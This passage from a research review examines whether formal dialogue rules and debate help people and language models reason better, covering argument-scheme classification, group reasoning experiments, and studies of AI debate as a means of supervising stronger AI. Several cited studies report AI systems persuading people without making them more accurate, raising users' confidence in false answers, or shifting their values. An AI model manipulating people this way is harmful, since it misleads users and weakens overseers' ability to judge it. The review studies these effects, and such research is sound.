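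They also used a second dataset of arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to fit given schemes. Four of its schemes also occur in EthiX, so they could compare human-written and machine-written arguments. The table gives the highest and lowest macro F1 across all models and prompts.

| Test set | Arguments | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthiX, seven schemes | 686 | 0.65 (Claude 3.5) | 0.15 (Llama 3.2) |
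| EthiX, enthymemes only | 339 | 0.62 (Claude 3.5) | 0.15 (Llama 3.2) |
| EthiX, four schemes | 339 | 0.72 (Claude 3.5) | 0.14 (Llama 3.2) |
| Machine-written, same four schemes | 394 | 1.00 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5) | 0.32 (Llama 3.2) |

Worked examples helped more than definitions or descriptions. Claude's best score on the full dataset came from combining examples with ChatGPT's descriptions; with only a plain instruction, it scored 0.56. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly made no difference to the larger models' scores or lowered them, though it sometimes helped the smaller models.

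Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that Claude scored higher than ERNIE, 0.65 to 0.63. The lead is too small to mean much, especially as ERNIE had to distinguish eight schemes and Claude only seven. It is more useful to know that Claude, a general model with 14 examples in its prompt, did about as well as ERNIE, which was trained on several hundred arguments. A team that writes new schemes for medicine or ethics will rarely have hundreds of labeled arguments to train on.

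The perfect scores on machine-written arguments would badly overestimate how well a dialogue system could follow people. Those arguments come with labels such as "major premise" and often contain part of the scheme's name, as in a premise stating that a doctor "is an expert in neuroscience". A Kialo user makes the same kind of argument by writing "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO."

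Claude's best score fell only from 0.65 to 0.62 on enthymemes, but these mostly lack a conclusion, which is easy to guess from the debate topic in the prompt. The test does not show whether models can supply a missing rule like the one in Trevor's remark about Tony Blair, which no debate topic would provide. The team also did not ask the models to write out the missing parts.

Among the human-written arguments, the models most often misclassified those from cause to effect, labelling them as arguments from consequences or from example. Arguments from expert opinion came second and were mistaken for the same two types. In a dialogue, such errors would lead a system to ask the wrong questions. If it took the remark about the WHO for an argument from consequences, it might ask whether masks have drawbacks, but not whether the WHO is a reliable source on the subject or what it actually said.

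Outside researchers have since used EthiX, the clearest case of others building on the group's work. In *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, presented at a workshop on argument mining, Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025) used the 499 arguments that fall under four of the schemes. They tested whether a model did better when it worked through a shortened version of the annotators' decision key, one question at a time, than when it chose a scheme directly.

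Both models did worse with the key than when they chose a scheme directly. BERT, an older model that Heinrich and colleagues trained on the data, fell from 0.72 to 0.68, and GPT-4o-mini, which they only prompted, fell from 0.63 to 0.44. The test used 40 arguments, ten per scheme, so BERT got only two fewer right with the key, while GPT-4o-mini got eight fewer. Many of GPT-4o-mini's errors began at the first question, whether the conclusion is about a course of action. It answered this correctly for only three of the ten arguments from consequences, probably because people often leave the recommended action unstated. Heinrich and colleagues were trying to improve classification, not to test Modgil's proposal about dialogue.

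### From labels to dialogues

A system could name every scheme correctly and still be poor at discussion, which also requires choosing questions worth asking, noticing when an answer misses the point, and knowing when to drop an objection. Neither the 2025 study nor the work by Heinrich and colleagues tested these skills or measured whether a person reasons better after talking to such a system.

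Bezou-Vrakatseli had looked at some of these skills informally in a short paper for the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023). When asked for the main arguments on each side of 22 ethical debates, ChatGPT covered a good range and did not seem to favor a side. It gave sensible reasons when it labeled arguments by scheme, but struggled to choose between similar schemes. Its replies to individual arguments were weaker. They appealed almost exclusively to consequences, whatever the other side had said, and read more like items from a list than like answers.

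When Bezou-Vrakatseli asked the models for whole debates, the prompt had to state that each speaker should challenge the other, and some results were strange. In a debate on euthanasia, the opponent defended terminally ill patients' "right to suffer through illness until their death". Naming a scheme in the prompt seemed to help. These are one researcher's impressions of 2023 models, without scores or a second judge, but they illustrate how a model can label arguments fairly well but answer them much less well.

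Other researchers have tried to improve such conversations by imposing rules on the model. In preliminary work, Snaith and Wells (2024, *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*) use a dialogue game to regulate what a language model contributes to a long conversation with a goal, while the model supplies the fluent language that formal games lack. The roadmap by Modgil and his colleagues relies on the same pairing, but dialogue games have a long history outside Modgil's work, so the similarity is not evidence of his influence.

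*Guided Reasoning* (Betz, 2024) cites the roadmap in one sentence on related work, as a proposal to make AI safer through joint inquiry by people and AI systems. Betz's system has a separate design, in which one AI guides another. The guide prompts the other model for possible answers to a problem and the pros and cons of each, and arranges these in a map. The other model then judges how plausible each claim is, starting with the outermost reasons and working inward, and ignores reasons it has already found implausible. This resembles the backward scoring in Modgil's dialogue games, except that the model's own judgment decides whether a claim is accepted.

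In a printed example, the system is asked whether Bob, who needs a cheap and reliable car, should buy a Mercedes. It mistakenly lists "Mercedes cars are expensive" among the reasons in favor. It still advises against the Mercedes because other objections outweigh the mistake, but in a closer case, one such error in linking arguments could reverse the verdict.

The work closest to Modgil's plans for medical education is by Shaheen and colleagues. They designed an inquiry game for human or artificial experts who have to agree on a recommendation. They discuss ProCLAIM and CONSULT as related systems but wrote their own rules, drawing on 14 medical papers about how specialists communicate. A participant can ask a colleague to explain, justify or clarify a statement, and the colleague has to answer before making another move. The game has no move for "I disagree", so someone who objects has to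 ask for reasons or offer a different view.

The rules can produce a record that does not match the conversation. In one worked example, a doctor calls a proposed blood test unnecessary and the colleague who proposed it gives way, but the test stays on the list of agreed recommendations because nobody has formally asked for a justification. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the game depends on assertive participants. The soundness proofs of Modgil's group would rule out this kind of mismatch for speakers who make every available move.

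Six final-year medical students in Barcelona tried the game as a web application. They discussed a patient with a thyroid disorder in two groups of three, choosing an opening phrase such as "Can you justify" from a menu and typing the rest. In interviews afterward, they said that the discussion had been productive and that they had learned from each other. One said that people rarely ask each other for clarification so directly, and that the question feels less personal when the program prompts it. However, half of the students found a request to "justify" a diagnosis aggressive, and half wanted a way to agree only in part.

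The students' remarks suggest one way scaffolding might work, by making it socially easier to challenge a colleague. The study did not test their reasoning, though. No real disagreement arose in either group, and all the participants were human. Nobody discussed the case without the game, so there is no way to tell whether the rules led to a better diagnosis than an ordinary conversation would have.

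## Experiments on whether dialogue corrects reasoning

No published experiment appears to have tested Modgil's own dialogue rules. Other researchers have tested the idea behind those rules, that people and AI systems reason better when they have to answer each other's arguments. The evidence is strongest for puzzles with a provable answer and much weaker for factual disputes and ethics.

### A logic puzzle alone and in groups

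The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

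Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to 143 undergraduates, of whom 32 worked alone and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with about 75% of the groups. In *Reasoning as a social competence*, Sperber and Mercier use this result to illustrate their theory. The groups seem to have done more than defer to a member who already knew the answer. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, only about 40% of groups this size would include someone who could.

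Later studies found smaller but still large gains. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) cite one study with success rates of 9% for people working alone and 50% for groups, and another with rates of 20% and 63%. They also cite evidence from a different logic problem that groups improve mainly because members exchange arguments, not because they follow whoever is most confident.

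People may be able to improve this way without discussion. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced face-to-face discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned roughly as much. The researchers attribute the learning to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. A dialogue system might therefore improve people's answers mainly by giving them information and feedback, with the rules of argument contributing little.

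### When groups do not improve

Massolo and colleagues tested whether groups also overcome belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They asked 239 Argentinian students to judge whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. About half worked alone and half in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. In one argument, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it follows from the premises only that some famous women are not writers.

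Groups were better than individuals at recognizing valid arguments (81% correct, against 68%) but not invalid ones (70% against 74%). Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, getting about half right, while individuals got 61%. The statistical test for this comparison counted every group member separately, although each group gave a single answer, so the groups' disadvantage may be due to chance. The lack of improvement is harder to dismiss, because it recurred when another 115 students judged the arguments alone, then in groups, then alone again. Belief bias did not fall significantly in either study.

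A broader criticism of Mercier and Sperber's theory is that discussion can make groups more extreme instead of more accurate. Psychologists use the term "group polarization" for the tendency of people who lean the same way to lean further after talking to each other. Mercier and Landemore reply that the theory predicts this for like-minded groups, and that the remedy is to include people who hold other views.

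The reply also fits the results on belief bias, since a group whose members all find a conclusion believable has little reason to look for a counterexample. But someone could use it to excuse any failure after the fact, unless researchers measure how much a group disagrees before the discussion starts. It also means that when people agree, Modgil's software would have to supply the missing objections as well as organize the conversation.

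*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered trials in which small groups discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot raised arguments that nobody had considered. This widened the range of arguments even when participants knew the bot was an AI. The result supports Modgil's claim that dialogue can extend the scope of human reasoning, though a wider range of arguments need not lead to a better conclusion.

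### People and models as judges of AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They studied debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate of this kind, two AI systems defend opposite answers assigned to them, and a separate judge decides which is correct. In a joint inquiry, by contrast, the speakers look for the answer themselves and may change their minds.

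Carro and colleagues analyzed answers from 507 online participants to questions about ten scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong answers roughly equal. Each person then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (true) or that it only funded research and then lost interest (false). In about two-thirds of cases, people who were right about the general statement were also right about the specific one, and people who were wrong about the general statement were wrong again.

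In the debate conditions, participants read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI that tried to persuade them of one answer, which was false in about half the cases. The table gives the share of people who chose the correct specific statement at each stage.

| What people did | Before | After reading or questioning | After discussion |
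|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Questioned a single AI | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. Of the 92 people in that condition, 19 went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Those who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still gave the wrong answer. The final score of 57.6% is modest, since 92 people guessing at random would score at least that high about one time in eleven. No group answered the question twice without a debate, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the debate.

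The people who questioned a single AI became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. This matters for Modgil's proposed systems, most of which put a person in conversation with one AI. However, the AI in this condition was told to persuade, and the 2024 roadmap recommends inquiry instead because of concerns about persuasion.

Group discussion after the debate added nothing, unlike in the Wason experiments. One likely reason is that someone who sees why the 7 card matters in the Wason task can prove it to the others. In the debate study, the participants had all read the same arguments about an unfamiliar subject, and none of them could prove which side was right.

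Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, with more mixed results than their paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate had little to correct.

To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten percentage points and that of GPT-4o by seven, but it moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further toward whichever belief it started with. The researchers also told models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been obeying the instruction to hold it, so it isn't clear that the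 model failed to follow the argument.

Disagreement seemed to matter for models as it does for people. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven drawn from different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the members of the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so either kind of variety could explain the gain.

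The study gives modest support to one of Modgil's two directions of scaffolding, in which AI arguments correct people. It did not test the other, in which a person argues a model out of a mistake, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), which argues for designing language models to improve people's arguments, cites evidence that models struggle to accept a valid counter-argument without abandoning their whole position. A person could win too easily against such a model and learn little from it.

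### Persuasion under formal rules

An AI can change people's minds without making them more accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. Listeners were not told which they were talking to. To test whether formal rules help, researchers need to distinguish persuasion from good reasoning.

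*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) comes closest to comparing dialogue with and without rules. People chose a topic and debated it against either ChatGPT (10 debates) or GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow a formal dialogue game (28 debates). The game was an educational model called DE, not Modgil's. Like his, it lets speakers assert claims and ask "why?", and it also lets them demand that the other side resolve an issue. In early trials the language model challenged almost everything people said, so the researchers limited its questions and added rules for conceding.

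Of the people who faced the model with the rules, 11% reported changing their minds, compared with 3% of those who faced ChatGPT. The first group was also more satisfied, and some of them said the questions made them examine their own views. But the samples were small, ChatGPT had different background instructions, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how often each side won. The study did not measure whether anyone's new opinion was better than the old one.

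To test the models' comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan had four models and five professional annotators assess the arguments in the transcripts, for example by judging whether a speaker had given relevant reasons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.86, while the models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to about 0.6. The models were also less likely than the annotators to name as winner the speaker whose arguments they had scored higher.

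The researchers conclude that models can sway people without understanding the debate. However, some models debated and others assessed the transcripts, so the study does not show that any single model both persuaded people and failed to understand the debate. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used rules closer to Modgil's, taken from a 2006 framework by his co-author Prakken. Thirteen students and nine AI set-ups, built on three models, took part in 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Members of the public who compared excerpts ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student. Under the formal rules, the AI set-ups ranked much lower and the students were competitive.

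Robinson and colleagues see this as a gap between fluency and argumentative strength, but the models may also have ranked lower partly because they were more willing to concede. A speaker lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and a debate that ran out of time or turns was a draw, so someone who never gave way could not lose. In an inquiry, willingness to concede could be a strength. Every debate used the same rules, so the study cannot show whether the rules improved anyone's reasoning.

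### Arguments about values

Researchers usually can't score answers to ethical questions as right or wrong, but they can still check what makes a speaker change position. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (originally titled *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*), Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, chosen because human commenters had disagreed most about them. The models debated for up to four rounds, with instructions to seek the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree.

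When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in 3.1% of disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%. GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models spoke in turn. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed within one round in nearly 90% of disputes if Claude went first, but in only 40% if GPT-4.1 went first.

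Across all the debates, each verdict already given in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same verdict by about nine and Gemini's by about five, but had almost no effect on Claude. Models that weighed only the quality of the arguments should not depend so heavily on who spoke first. The three models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once.

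Modgil's test would remove part of this effect because it decides the winner by the content of the arguments, regardless of their order. It would not help if speaking second led a model to leave out an objection.

Discussion can also make models' moral judgments more utilitarian. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated moral dilemmas alone and after discussing them in groups, and they gave more weight to the best overall outcome after discussion. This shift counts as a correction only if utilitarianism is right.

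People's values can also shift, even when the AI is told not to take a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some participants discussed a dilemma with a model that acted as a "thinking partner" and was told never to recommend an answer. Others read a fixed AI-written text that presented existing considerations. Talking to the model temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns. The roadmap's Socratic AI could likewise influence what users care about without taking a position.

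### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared how accurately the same people and models reason, or how considered their ethical judgments are, with and without formal dialogue rules. Such an experiment could give each pair of person and model matched sets of questions, and randomly choose which sets they discuss freely and which they discuss under the rules. For factual questions, the researchers would count correct answers. For ethical ones, they could check whether people still hold their view a week later, after reading the strongest objections to it, and whether they can explain why those objections fail.

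Participants should also read the same arguments without a conversation, to separate the effect of dialogue from that of new information. The models should be tested outside a conversation too, because *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that they reason worse when a task is part of one. Otherwise, rules that only made up for this loss could look like an improvement.
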